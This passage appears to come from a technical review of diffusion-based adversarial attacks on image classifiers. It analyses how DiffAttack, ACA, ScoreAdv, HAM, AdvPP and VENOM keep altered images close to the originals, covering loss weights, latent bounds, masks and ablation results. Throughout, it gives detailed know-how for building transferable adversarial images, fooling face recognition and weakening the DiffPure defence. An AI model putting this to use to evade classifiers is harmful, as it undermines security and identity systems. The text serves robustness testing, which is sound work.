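At DiffAttack's weight of 100, this alteration adds 8 to the total loss. Cross-entropy, the classification loss, has a weight of 10, so the alteration lowers the total loss only if it raises cross-entropy by more than 0.8. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the surrogate's probability for the correct class, so a rise of 0.8 cuts that probability to 45% of its previous value, for example from 90% to 40%.

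With averaging over the map's four entries, the same change gives a distance of 0.02 and a much smaller penalty of 2. Cross-entropy then needs to rise by only 0.2, which takes the probability from 90% to 74%.

The two readings differ far more on real maps, because the finest maps have 614,656 entries instead of four. A tester who implements the paper's formula literally and copies the weight of 100 will get a much stronger constraint than the one used for DiffAttack's published results. The attack would probably fail to change the surrogate's prediction, and the cause could be hard to find.

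### Changes that cost nothing

Suppose the alteration turns the brown dog black and leaves both rows unchanged. The squared distance is then zero, so there is no penalty at any weight, and the optimiser can keep any rise in cross-entropy from the new colour. Replacing the dog with another animal of the same outline might also add very little penalty, because the map records which areas belong together and not what they show. Since the loss penalises other changes more, it may even push the attack towards these.

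This matters most where colour determines the label. Chen and colleagues ran several attacks on a thousand bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 dataset, where the labels are species such as the clay-colored sparrow and the black-throated sparrow. One of the attacks, NCF, recolours the image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reduced the other two classifiers' accuracy to 18.3% on the birds, compared with 42.2% on a set of car photographs. Without an attack, the classifiers scored between 74% and 81% on both sets. Chen and colleagues concluded that NCF had changed the colours that define the species, so some of its successes were pictures that no longer matched their original label.

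DiffAttack shows no such pattern. In the same setting it left 18.0% accuracy on the birds and 14.1% on the cars, so its results don't seem to depend on colour-coded labels. But its self-attention loss doesn't prevent the problem, so a tester working with birds, ripe and unripe fruit or traffic lights needs a separate check on colour.

### How much the loss helps

The DiffAttack paper adds its controls one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

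| Steps back, of 20 | Self-attention loss | Tuned empty-prompt embeddings | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 | No | No | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 62.3 | 0.126 |

The third row shows the effect of the self-attention loss, which lowered FID by 3.2 points and LPIPS by 0.011. Halving the inversion depth lowered FID about ten times as much and LPIPS about twenty times as much.

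The FID improvement looks larger when compared with the score for unaltered photographs, which is 57.8. At five steps, only 8.9 points were left to remove, and the self-attention loss removed over a third of them. LPIPS, the better guide here, shows a more modest improvement of about 8%. The table doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs, so there is some doubt about differences this small.

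Chen and colleagues say that the shallower inversion did much to preserve structure, while the self-attention loss improved texture. That is odd for a loss meant to hold the layout, but the shallow inversion probably leaves little besides texture for it to improve.

By the same reasoning, the loss might help more at ten steps, where the layout is not yet fixed. An attack that needs a deep inversion might therefore benefit more from it than DiffAttack did, but the table has no row for the loss at ten steps.

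The choice of surrogate also limits what the ablation can establish, because a loss weight that preserves the picture well with one surrogate can preserve it less well with another. Of the six surrogates in the paper's main comparison, Inception-v3 led to the smallest changes. With ConvNeXt and the same loss at the same weight, the finished pictures had an FID of 73.3 and an LPIPS of 0.154. ConvNeXt also gave much better transfer, so with its gradients, larger changes may have helped the attack enough to outweigh the penalty for making them.

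The table does not include attack success. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues varied only the weight of the self-attention loss and chose 100 to balance transfer against imperceptibility.

### The cross-attention loss has the opposite purpose

Of DiffAttack's two attention losses, only the self-attention loss preserves the original picture's content. The other is meant to help the attack, though the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes both as regularization terms.

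Chen and colleagues justify the cross-attention loss by treating Stable Diffusion as an extra surrogate. It can link the word "pineapple" to the right part of a picture, so they reason that it must have learned something about recognising pineapples. If the altered latent also disrupts that link, they expect the finished picture to be more likely to fool classifiers that the attack never used.

With C for the name of the correct class, the loss is

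$$L_{\text{transfer}} = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{Average}(\mathrm{Cross}(z_t, t, C))\big)$$

DiffAttack averages the cross-attention maps for the class name over all the denoising steps, then minimises the variance of the result across the picture. This spreads the attention evenly, so it is no longer concentrated on the object. The attention doesn't have to weaken, because a map with 0.5 at every position has the same loss of zero as one with 0.01 everywhere.

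In the implementation, this loss uses only 7×7 maps, so each position covers 32×32 pixels. The loss can disturb an object's rough location but not its exact outline.

The loss has a weight of 10,000 because the variances are tiny. At each position, the softmax divides the attention among all the prompt's tokens, most of which are padding, so the class name may get only a small share. Suppose it gets 0.05 on the object and 0.01 on the background, and each covers half the picture. The variance is then 0.02² = 0.0004, which the weight multiplies to 4. Reducing the variance to zero would therefore lower the total loss as much as raising cross-entropy by 0.4.

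The measured benefit is small. These are the results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of ten other classifiers | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| Average accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Accuracy of the surrogate | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| FID | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| LPIPS | 0.125 | 0.126 |

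Judging by these results, the self-attention loss is barely worth using. On a thousand photographs, 1.1 points is an average of 11 more mistakes per classifier. A third of the total gain comes from VGG-19, whose accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.6%, while the vision transformer ViT-B and the two MLP-Mixer classifiers hardly changed. The surrogate classified 30 more pictures correctly, probably because the optimiser had another term to minimise, and the adversarially trained classifiers also did slightly better. The pictures moved a little further from the originals.

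Other parts of DiffAttack contribute far more to transfer. When Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model and altered pixels directly, the ten classifiers' accuracy averaged 74.5%. Working through the diffusion model lowered it by 8 points, to 66.5%, even without the cross-attention loss. That version used the class name as the prompt, and without the class name accuracy was 3.5 points higher, at 70.0%.

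Extending the cross-attention loss made the attack less effective on other classifiers. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues put the surrogate's five most likely classes in the prompt and rewarded the attack for moving attention, and the surrogate's prediction, from the first class to the other four. The surrogate's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 5.9%, but the average accuracy of the other classifiers rose from 65.4% to 69.1%. The wrong classes that are closest for one classifier are evidently not always closest for the others.

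An ordinary second surrogate works much better than the implicit one. Using VGG-19 and ResNet-50 together, without the cross-attention loss, brought the average accuracy of nine other classifiers down to 27.1%. DiffAttack with VGG-19 and the loss left the same nine at 40.1%. Image quality didn't drop, with an FID of 62.1 for the pair and 63.9 for VGG-19 alone. The cross-attention loss saves the memory that a second classifier would take, but a tester with enough memory for both classifiers has little reason to use it.

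### Later attacks that keep or drop the self-attention loss

*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) reuses the self-attention loss almost unchanged. The method alters a portrait so that face-recognition software mistakes it for somebody else. It records the self-attention maps at every denoising step before altering the portrait, computes them again afterwards, and penalises the difference.

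This loss has a clearer purpose for faces than for ImageNet photographs. The attack pulls the portrait towards a particular target face, and without a loss to counter that pull, the result can start to resemble the target's features more than the original person's. The paper doesn't also hold the cross-attention maps in place because earlier research on editing had found that copying them from the source image can stop the edit from working, whereas self-attention maps preserve shape and geometry.

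Other recent attacks preserve the picture in other ways. IDATA, the 2026 attack by Pan and colleagues, measures a perceptual distance between the finished pictures, and this distance does respond to colour. StealthDiffusion, by Pei and colleagues, adds a module called Control-VAE to keep the image consistent. *Latent Transfer Attack* has no denoising network, so it can't compare that network's self-attention maps.

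The loss is also harder to apply in newer generators. Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the feature grid in stages and enlarges it again, and it has separate layers for self-attention and cross-attention. Flux, a more recent generator, uses a transformer instead. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025), which studies how to remove concepts from Flux and bring them back, notes that Flux has no explicit cross-attention module. Image positions and words enter the same attention layers as a single sequence, so one large table contains both kinds of attention.

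A self-attention loss for Flux would have to use only the image-to-image part of that table, where the rows no longer add up to 1. Suppose the dog's row gives 0.63 to the dog, 0.07 to the lawn and 0.30 to the prompt. An alteration then lowers the prompt's share to 0.10, which raises the dog and lawn weights to 0.81 and 0.09. The dog still attends to itself nine times as much as to the lawn, so the layout hasn't changed. But the squared distance between the image parts is 0.18² + 0.02² = 0.0328, and the loss would penalize it. Rescaling each row to add up to 1 removes the problem, since both versions become (0.9, 0.1). This is especially important for attacks, such as DiffAttack, that deliberately disturb attention to the prompt.

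In Flux, the self-attention maps would also all have the same resolution. Flux groups its latent into 2×2 patches, so a 224-pixel picture becomes 14×14 = 196 positions in every layer. The loss could no longer use the fine 28×28 maps or the coarse 4×4 maps that it has in Stable Diffusion.

*Adv-TGD* (2026) presents an attack on face recognition that uses a pixel mask to control the change to the image. Most of its experiments use Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it also works with Flux. There, it converts between the patch sequence and the image to apply the mask, and it trains small additions to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layers. Because this training changes the attention maps, they can serve as a fixed reference only if they come from a copy of the original generator.

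The Flux version reached a structural similarity above 0.98 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 decibels. That ratio corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 9 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. If the mask leaves the background untouched, those pixels raise both scores, so the scores may be lower for the face alone.

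## Keeping the latent close to its starting point

A self-attention loss controls layout and little else. An attack can also use a simpler control that keeps the altered latent, or the picture made from it, close to the original. The simplest version limits how much each value can change.

### ACA's bound and update

ACA combines a latent bound with a small penalty on the squared error between the finished picture and the original. Chen and colleagues maximise

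$$L_{ce}(x', y) - \beta\, L_{mse}(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa$$

with β = 0.1 and κ = 0.1. Here L_ce is the surrogate's cross-entropy, L_mse is the squared error, and δ is the change to the fully inverted latent z_T. The picture x′ comes from running 50 denoising steps on z_T + δ.

The attack starts from δ = 0 and runs for ten rounds. Each round produces a picture, classifies it, and updates a running gradient g and then the change δ:

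$$g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1}$$

$$\delta_k = \Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

The division gives every round's gradient the same total size, and with μ = 1 earlier gradients keep their full weight. The sign function then keeps only the sign of each entry, so every number in the latent moves up or down by the full step of η = 0.04, however little it matters to the classifier. The projection Π_κ limits each number's total change from its starting value to between −0.1 and 0.1.

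If the running gradient for a number in the latent keeps the same sign, that number has changed by 0.04 after one round and 0.08 after two. The third step would bring the change to 0.12, but the projection cuts it to 0.10, where it stays for the other seven rounds. If the sign flips, the number needs five more rounds to reach the opposite limit. Flips probably become rare, because new gradients have to outweigh the sum of all the earlier ones. Most of the latent is therefore likely to finish at or near the limit, where the gradient determines only the direction of the change because the bound sets its size.

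### The skip gradient

The gradient in this update is approximate. ACA uses a shortcut for the 50 denoising steps, called the skip gradient, which computes the gradient at the clean latent and multiplies it by the constant 1/√ᾱ. Chen and colleagues give this constant as 14.58 for the noisiest latent.

The value of this constant factor doesn't affect the resulting pictures, because dividing the gradient by its total size cancels it. But the shortcut also assumes that each number in the noise affects only the matching number in the clean latent, and by the same amount everywhere.

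Real denoising lets distant positions influence one another. The attack may change the noise at a truck's wheel to darken the wheel, but the shortcut leaves out the effect of this change on the street. The shortcut also weakens the squared-error penalty, because the penalty's gradient passes through it too. If a wall comes out wrong, the penalty adjusts the noise at the wall, even when a change at the wheel caused the problem.

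### How a tenth of the latent becomes a different picture

A bound of 0.1 sounds strict. For a 512-pixel picture, Stable Diffusion's latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. If every one of them moves by 0.1, the whole change has a length of

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{16{,}384} = 0.1 \times 128 = 12.8$$

The inverted latent resembles Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its length is about 128, and the attack can move it by a tenth of that. The ratio is the same for a 224-pixel picture, where the attack can move the latent by 5.6 and the latent's length is 56.

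Chen and colleagues assume that an extremely small δ leaves the content consistent with the original. Whether 0.1 is small enough depends on how much denoising amplifies it. They estimate that denoising multiplies a change by 14.58, which takes an average growth of only 5.5% per step over 50 steps. A change of 0.1 in the noise then becomes 1.46 in the clean latent, where values have a standard deviation of about 1. The estimate is rough, but it is no reason to expect a small change in the picture.

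In the noising formula, the clean latent has a weight of about 0.07 at the last noise level, so it contributes a length of about 8.8 to the noisy latent. The attack is allowed to change the noisy latent by more than that, up to 12.8. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger to the photograph's content, because DDIM inversion also stores information about the photograph in the rest of the latent. But that information is in the exact pattern of the noise, which the attack alters.

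The altered latent also remains ordinary noise. If δ is perpendicular to the latent, the latent's length rises only from 128 to √(128² + 12.8²) ≈ 128.6. The generator can therefore still turn it into a natural photograph, though not necessarily the original.

The measurements support this. Classifiers mislabelled 6.8% of the original photographs and 7.4% of the unaltered reconstructions, so inversion alone added very few errors. The bound leaves enough room for a strong attack. With changes inside it, the average success rate on classifiers other than the surrogate was between 54% and 60%, depending on the surrogate.

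It also allows a large visible change. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an LPIPS of 0.71 to 0.73 for ACA's images, nearly twice the IDATA paper's figure. Its figure for DiffAttack, about 0.24, is also much higher than the IDATA paper's, so the two papers probably computed LPIPS differently. In both papers, though, ACA's LPIPS is about three times DiffAttack's.

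The examples Chen and colleagues count as successes include a hot-air balloon with a new texture under a sky of a different colour, and a strawberry that has changed shape. In other examples the main subject changes, and they suspect that the automatic captions described those photographs badly. Pan and colleagues, who introduced SCA, say that small latent changes in attacks like ACA often cause noticeable shifts in meaning. SCA also limits how far the latent can move, yet its pictures stay much closer to the originals, so a limit of this kind evidently doesn't determine how much the picture changes.

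### The squared-error penalty is tiny

ACA's other anchor, L_mse, compares the finished picture with the original, but its weight is very low, at 0.1. If L_mse is an average over pixel values between 0 and 1, as the name "mean square error" suggests, it can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if every value flips between black and white. The weighted penalty is then at most 0.1, which a rise of about 0.1 in cross-entropy would offset. A drop in the surrogate's probability for the correct class from 90% to 81% produces a rise of that size.

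Realistic changes incur a far smaller penalty. If every pixel value moves by 25 levels out of 255, the squared error is about 0.01 and the penalty about 0.001. Lowering the correct class's probability from 90% to 1% raises cross-entropy by 4.5, so the penalty does almost nothing to restrain the optimiser.

Summing the squared errors instead of averaging them would multiply the penalty by 786,432 for a 512-pixel picture, and the attack would probably fail. A tester who copies the weight of 0.1 has to check whether the code sums or averages, as with DiffAttack's self-attention loss.

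Squared error is also the wrong measure for some purposes. Shifting a striped shirt sideways by one stripe can produce a large error, even though viewers wouldn't mind the change. A small change to the lettering on a sign adds little error, even though it may change the meaning.

### What ACA's ablation covers

Two other parts of the attack improve transfer in the main paper's ablation, which uses ViT-B as the surrogate. Adding momentum (the running gradient) helps considerably, and adding a smooth function that brings pixel values outside 0 to 1 back into that range, while still passing on a gradient, helps further.

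ACA's ablation doesn't vary the bound κ or remove the squared-error penalty, so it can't show how much either one lowers the attack's success rate. Judging by the arithmetic, removing the penalty would change little, but changing κ should matter a great deal. Testers using ACA would therefore learn more from trying κ = 0.05 and κ = 0.02 than from adjusting the penalty weight β. They would also need a smaller step size, because a step of 0.04 would reach a bound of 0.02 in the first round.

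### Mixing the original back in at every step

An attack can also mix parts of the original image back in during generation. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) does this with an OpenAI diffusion model that works directly on pixels, so the mixing acts on the noisy image rather than on a compressed latent. Because the attack starts from random noise and uses no inversion, all its information about the original photograph comes from this mixing.

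Each of the 1,000 denoising steps has three parts. The generator takes an ordinary step guided by the correct class, which gives x̄. The attack then pushes the noisy image towards a chosen wrong class, y_tar:

$$\tilde x_{t-1} = \bar x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s_a\, \nabla \log p_f(y_{tar} \mid \bar x_{t-1})$$

Here p_f is the attacked classifier's probability, σ_t is the strength of the sampler's noise at that step, and s_a = 0.3 sets the strength of the push. Finally, the attack adds fresh noise to the reference photograph, up to the same noise level, and blends it in:

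$$x_{t-1} = (1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1} + m\odot x^{ref}_{t-1}$$

The mask m holds a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The reference replaces the generated image where m is 1 and does not constrain the generator or the attack where m is 0.

Huang and Tang get the mask from ScoreCAM, a method for finding the parts of a picture that a classifier relies on. ScoreCAM enlarges each of the classifier's internal activation maps and uses it to cover part of the picture. If the classifier still gives the correct class a high score, that map gets a high weight. The mask is the weighted sum of the maps.

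Even a weak mask has a strong effect when the blending is repeated. If we ignore the noise, one blend leaves 90% of the difference between a background pixel with m = 0.1 and the reference, and 50 blends leave 0.5%, unless the generator or the attack puts it back. Changes made early, when the layout is forming, therefore tend to disappear, while those from the last few steps can survive. At the last step the reference has no noise left, so a pixel with m = 1 comes out exactly as in the photograph.

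Mask values between 0 and 1 reduce the noise in the blend. The new noise added to the reference is independent of the noise in the generated image, so at m = 0.5 the blend's noise variance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 times the normal amount. The generator is trained for the normal amount, so the mismatch may disturb fine detail in these areas.

The mask protects the regions the classifier relies on, which aren't always the ones a person would use. If a classifier recognises tow trucks partly by the road, ScoreCAM will protect some of the road and may leave part of the truck unprotected. Changes to the protected regions would also do the most to fool the classifier, so protecting them probably makes the attack succeed less often.

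The ablation can't confirm that, because it has no run without the reference. It compares three ways of making the mask, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Mask | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on Mixer-B | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 92.6% | 43.1% | 63.0% | 56.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 93.1% | 43.5% | 62.8% | 54.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 97.6% | 46.7% | 65.3% | 44.9 |

ScoreCAM gives both better pictures and more successful attacks, so the choice of mask matters, and improving the pictures doesn't have to make the attack less successful. However, the table doesn't show how much of the photograph each mask covers, and a mask that covered less would also make the attack easier.

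Another test varies the number of final denoising steps in which the attack perturbs the latent. Using more steps makes the attack succeed more often but lowers image quality, much as a deeper inversion does. To measure how much the anchor weakens the attack, a tester could multiply the mask by 0.5 or 0 and repeat the attack with everything else fixed.

### Correcting the latent at each step

ACA alters the latent once, then denoises it for 50 steps without correcting it. Wang and colleagues call this a free fall. They found that the gap between the noise predicted along the clean path and the noise predicted along the altered path grows with every step. Their attack, HAM, instead makes a small change at each step and corrects the latent immediately afterwards.

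HAM inverts the photograph over 12 of 30 steps and stores the clean latent z*_t for each one. Each denoising step then proceeds as follows.

1. The attack runs the remaining denoising steps as a trial, decodes the result and computes the gradient of the classification loss.
2. It combines this gradient with earlier ones, removes the component that points along the predicted noise, and moves every number in the latent up or down by a fixed amount. That amount starts at 0.035 and shrinks as the noise level falls.
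3. It resets the mean and the spread of each latent channel to those of the stored clean latent.
4. The generator takes one denoising step without a prompt.

The anchor is in step 3. For each channel, with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

$$\hat z_t \leftarrow \mu(z^*_t) + \sigma(z^*_t)\,\frac{\hat z_t - \mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}$$

The operation comes from style transfer, where it gives one picture the overall look of another without moving anything. It therefore does roughly the opposite of a self-attention loss, restricting broad shifts, which can include a colour cast or a change in contrast, but not changes in arrangement.

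Correcting each channel's mean and standard deviation still leaves the attack free to rearrange the values within it. Suppose a channel has four positions with clean values (1, 1, −1, −1), which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the attack adds 0.3 to every value, the correction removes the change entirely. If the attack turns the values into (−1, −1, 1, 1), which swaps the two halves of the picture, the mean and standard deviation don't change, so the correction does nothing. Stable Diffusion's latent has four channels, so the correction constrains only eight statistics of a latent with thousands of values.

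Resetting the mean and standard deviation may also leave most of HAM's own changes in place. Suppose a step moves half the numbers in a channel up by 0.035 and the other half down by the same amount, in a pattern unrelated to the latent. The mean stays the same, and a standard deviation of 1 grows to √(1 + 0.035²), or about 1.0006. Resetting it to 1 shrinks the channel by about 0.06%. The correction matters when a step moves the numbers more in one direction than the other, or when small shifts add up over several steps.

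Step 2 also restricts the attack. Wang and colleagues treat the predicted noise as the direction that leads away from natural pictures, and remove the part of the gradient that lies along it. But the attack then takes the sign of each number in what remains, which can bring back some of the removed part. For example, (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), but its signs, (1, −1), are not. The projection also removes only one direction, so the attack can still change the picture in most ways.

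In the ablation, Wang and colleagues start from a multi-step attack with ordinary prompt guidance, which has an FID of 69.7 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They then drop the prompt and replace cross-attention by routing the image features through the self-attention layers twice. This lowers the FID to 62.9 but doesn't improve transfer. Next they add the projected gradients with momentum, which greatly improve transfer. Finally, they add the per-step correction, which they say improves both transfer and image quality, though they give no figures for it in the text.

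The only large improvement in picture quality whose size is reported therefore comes from a change that does not use the original picture. HAM's finished images have an LPIPS of about 0.20, compared with more than 0.7 for ACA in the same tests. Much of that gap probably comes from inverting 40% of the way instead of all the way. Measuring the correction's own effect would require removing only step 3 and comparing LPIPS as well as FID.

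### A learned distance to the original

All these anchors treat the original as a single point. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, replace it with a range of pictures that show the same thing. Their attack, AdvPP, draws a picture x′ from a product of two probability distributions:

$$p_{adv}(x') \propto p_{vic}(x')\; p_{dis}(x' \mid x)$$

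The victim distribution p_vic is high for pictures that fool the classifier, and the distance distribution p_dis is high for pictures close to the original x. A picture needs a reasonably high value under both.

The usual weighted sum is a special case of this. Let p_vic be exp(−c·f), where f is a loss that is low when the classifier is fooled, and let p_dis be exp(−D), where D is the distance from the original picture. The logarithm of their product is then −c·f − D, plus a constant. If D is a squared error, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the original, so any two pictures with the same squared error are equally acceptable. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left may therefore lower p_dis more than smudging its face.

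For ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues use a diffusion model as p_dis. They fine-tune it on the one original until it mostly produces variations of that picture. Each denoising step then draws the next image from

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\mu(x_t) - \tfrac{c}{T}\,\Sigma\,\nabla f(\hat x_0),\; \Sigma\right)$$

Here μ and Σ are the fine-tuned model's mean and variance for the step, T is the number of steps, and x̂₀ is the model's current estimate of the clean picture. Without the middle term, this is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. The middle term shifts the mean towards pictures that fool the classifier, and c controls how strongly.

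AdvPP allows any variation that is plausible under the fine-tuned model, such as a turned head or different grass, without anyone specifying it in advance. It sets no hard limit on how far any single picture can change, and because it samples, two runs on the same photograph give different results. An appendix describes a further control, starting from a partly noised copy of the original instead of pure noise. It doesn't give the starting noise level used for the published results, so a tester who wants to repeat them has to guess it.

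Zhang and colleagues rotated, shifted and warped handwritten digits in ways they considered harmless, then trained a small generative model on the results. Unlike the other anchors here, this one lets the tester decide which changes count as the same content. It works for digits because the list of harmless changes is short, but nobody has a comparable list for photographs of dogs.

The digit version also discards samples that don't fool the surrogate, which guarantees 100% success against it. From the rest, it keeps those that a different classifier most confidently recognises as the original digit. 61.4% of the digits still fooled a standard version of the surrogate's network, against 15.1% for a pixel attack, even though choosing pictures that another classifier gets right ought to hurt transfer.

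For photographs, the paper varies c with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Raising c from 5 to 10 to 20 increased the average success rate on other classifiers and defences from 51.6% to 55.9% to 59.6%. The share of pairs in which people mistook the original for the altered picture fell from 31.2% to 28.3% to 25.4%, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart. Each doubling of c raised the success rate by about 4 points and lowered the rate of mistakes by 2.9 points. ACA, ScoreAdv and HAM have no such figures for their anchors.

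The test doesn't show what the fine-tuning contributes, because the paper includes no run with the ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues admit that fine-tuning for every photograph, which APA also requires, is slow. Fazlija and colleagues later had people rate images from both AdvPP and ACA. Those ratings are better evidence of whether the changes look natural than any distance in the latent.

### Stopping the push early

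An attack can also limit the change without measuring it, by stopping as soon as it has succeeded. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) inverts a photograph with DDIM and adds a small adversarial push after each denoising step, using a running average of gradients. It has no content term and no bound. It turns the push off once the surrogate gives the intended wrong answer, and turns it on again if later denoising undoes the effect. After two failed attempts, the push stays on.

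This limits how long the attack can run, but not what kinds of change it can make. A photograph that is quickly misclassified may change very little, while one that the classifier keeps getting right goes through the full attack. The pictures that change most are therefore probably those that show their subject most clearly.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tested the switch on pictures generated from random noise, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The switch lowered the FID from 36.1 to 15.1 without momentum and from 32.5 to 14.5 with it. These scores compare the altered pictures with unaltered generated ones, so they can't be compared directly with the ImageNet figures. The attack's success rate on the surrogate stayed at about 99%. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans pictures with a diffusion model, the success rate fell from 50.7% to 43.7% without momentum and from 49.3% to 45.6% with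 it.

That fits the idea that a picture just past the surrogate's decision boundary is easy to push back. The switch doesn't reduce the attack's success rate on the surrogate, but it reduces it by 4 to 7 points when a defence is in place. Testing only on the surrogate would miss this drop.

The results on real photographs are less encouraging. When VENOM was set to produce any wrong label, as DiffAttack does, its LPIPS was 0.186 compared with DiffAttack's 0.140, and it fooled ViT-B 40.6% of the time compared with 50.4%. When it was set to produce one particular wrong label, its LPIPS matched DiffAttack's, but its success rate on ViT-B fell to 17.2%. Stopping early may still be useful alongside a method that anchors the latent to its starting point, especially for a tester who has the target model's weights and doesn't need the attack to transfer to other models.

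## Confining the change to one region or to coarse detail

Limits on the latent usually apply to the whole picture. An attack can instead change only one region, usually the labeled object, or only the coarse part of the latent.

### Turning a cross-attention map into a mask

The attack needs a mask to confine the change to one region. Stable Diffusion can supply one without a separate segmentation model, because its cross-attention map for an object's name has high values where the object is. Chen and colleagues tried this for DiffAttack and describe it in an appendix on ideas that had little success. They make the mask in three steps.

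1. Average the cross-attention maps for the class name over all the denoising steps.
2. Divide the result by its largest value and enlarge it to the size of the picture. This gives a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1.
3. For a hard mask, change every value above 0.5 to 1 and all the others to 0.

The surrogate then classifies a blend of the generator's picture x′ and the original x:

$$M \odot x' + (1-M)\odot x$$

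Unlike in ScoreAdv, a mask value of 1 lets the whole change through and 0 keeps the original pixels.

Dividing by the largest value makes soft masks weaken the change over most of the object, and it can make hard masks miss part of the object. Suppose the attention to "dog" peaks at 0.10 on the dog's face and is 0.04 across its body. Dividing by 0.10 gives the body a mask value of 0.4. A soft mask then lets through 40% of the change on the body, and a hard mask with a cutoff above 0.4 lets through none.

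*Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) describes a way to protect photographs from text-guided editing. A fixed threshold of 0.02 on the attention map for the word "sunset" selected only a small part of the sunset, so the method uses a threshold that adapts to the map.

*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) avoids thresholds by using a penalty:

$$\left\|(1-A)\odot(z^{adv}-z)\right\|_1$$

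A is an attention map at the latent's resolution, and z and z^adv are the original and altered latents. The penalty for the same change is nine times as large where A is 0.1 as where it is 0.9. Because the penalty is a weighted term, it doesn't set a hard limit on the change.

### What the masks cost DiffAttack

Chen and colleagues tested the masks with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They enlarged the map either by copying each value into a square block ("nearest") or by blending neighbouring values ("bilinear").

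| | Accuracy of Inception-v3 | Average accuracy of ten other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 80.5% | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| No mask | 13.9% | 65.4% | 62.3 |
| Hard mask, bilinear | 18.3% | 73.3% | 59.3 |
| Hard mask, nearest | 17.8% | 74.2% | 59.1 |
| Soft mask, bilinear | 18.4% | 76.5% | 58.8 |

(The paper gives an average of 89.4% for unaltered images, but that figure includes Inception-v3. The other ten average 90.2%.)

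Without a mask, the attack lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by 24.8 points. The soft mask shrinks that drop by about 45%, to 13.7 points, but it also cuts the excess FID over unaltered images by about 78%, from 4.5 to 1.0.

The bilinear hard mask gives up 32% of the effect and removes 67% of the excess FID. Switching to the soft mask gives up another 3.2 points of accuracy and improves FID by only half a point, which is a poor trade unless the hard mask leaves visible edges, as it sometimes does. Chen and colleagues found that masks better preserved the lettering on a hot-air balloon, but hard masks tended to produce blocky artefacts. If the masks come from the same 7×7 maps as DiffAttack's cross-attention loss, each block is 32 pixels wide.

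Restoring the original background pixels also removes the errors that compression and inversion introduced there, so confining the attack does not account for all of the FID gain. These errors can be considerable. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports an LPIPS of 0.118 for 256-pixel pictures that only went through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

Most of the loss in attack strength appears on classifiers other than the surrogate. With the soft mask, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on the surrogate, Inception-v3, and by 11.1 points on the other classifiers. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ObjectAdv*, ran DiffAttack with and without its mask, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and found an even larger gap. The success rate fell from 96.3% to 92.1% on ResNet-50, but from 62.0% to 36.7% on average across five other classifiers. Those five mislabel about 8% of unaltered photographs anyway, so the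 mask removed about 47% of the attack's effect on them. That is close to the 45% found with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a different set of targets.

### Why the background matters

Chen and colleagues suggest that masks weaken transfer because classifiers use the background as well as the object, and a masked attack leaves the background unchanged.

*ObjectCompose* (2024) changes the background of real photographs and leaves the object alone. In its tests, classifiers were less robust to these changes than object detection and segmentation models were.

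But a mask also reduces the total amount of change, which would weaken the attack even if classifiers ignored the background. DiffAttack's trial can't separate the two effects because it didn't include a mask of the same size elsewhere in the picture. Zhao and colleagues tried a random mask in their own attack, and the success rate on ResNet-50 was 84.6%, compared with 99.2% for a mask on the object. Location therefore seems to matter, though the paper doesn't say how much of the picture each mask covered. A tester could learn more by inverting the mask so that only the background changes.

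An attack can also use the background deliberately. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, add a second object to the background, called the carrier, to draw changes away from the main subject. (The lead author of APA is a different Jiang.) Their attack runs on Flux and aims at one particular wrong class. Each step scales the gradient for the whole picture to a fixed size, so a large gradient in one region leaves less of the update for the others. If g_S, g_C and g_R are the gradients for the subject, the carrier and the rest of the picture, the update to the subject is proportional to

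$$\frac{\|g_S\|}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|^2+\|g_C\|^2+\|g_R\|^2}}$$

Suppose the subject's gradient has length 3 and the gradient of the rest of the image has length 4. Without a carrier, the ratio of the subject's gradient length to the full gradient's length is 3/√(3² + 4²) = 3/5 = 0.6. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 lowers the ratio to 3/13, or about 0.23. This assumes that the carrier leaves the other two gradients unchanged, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

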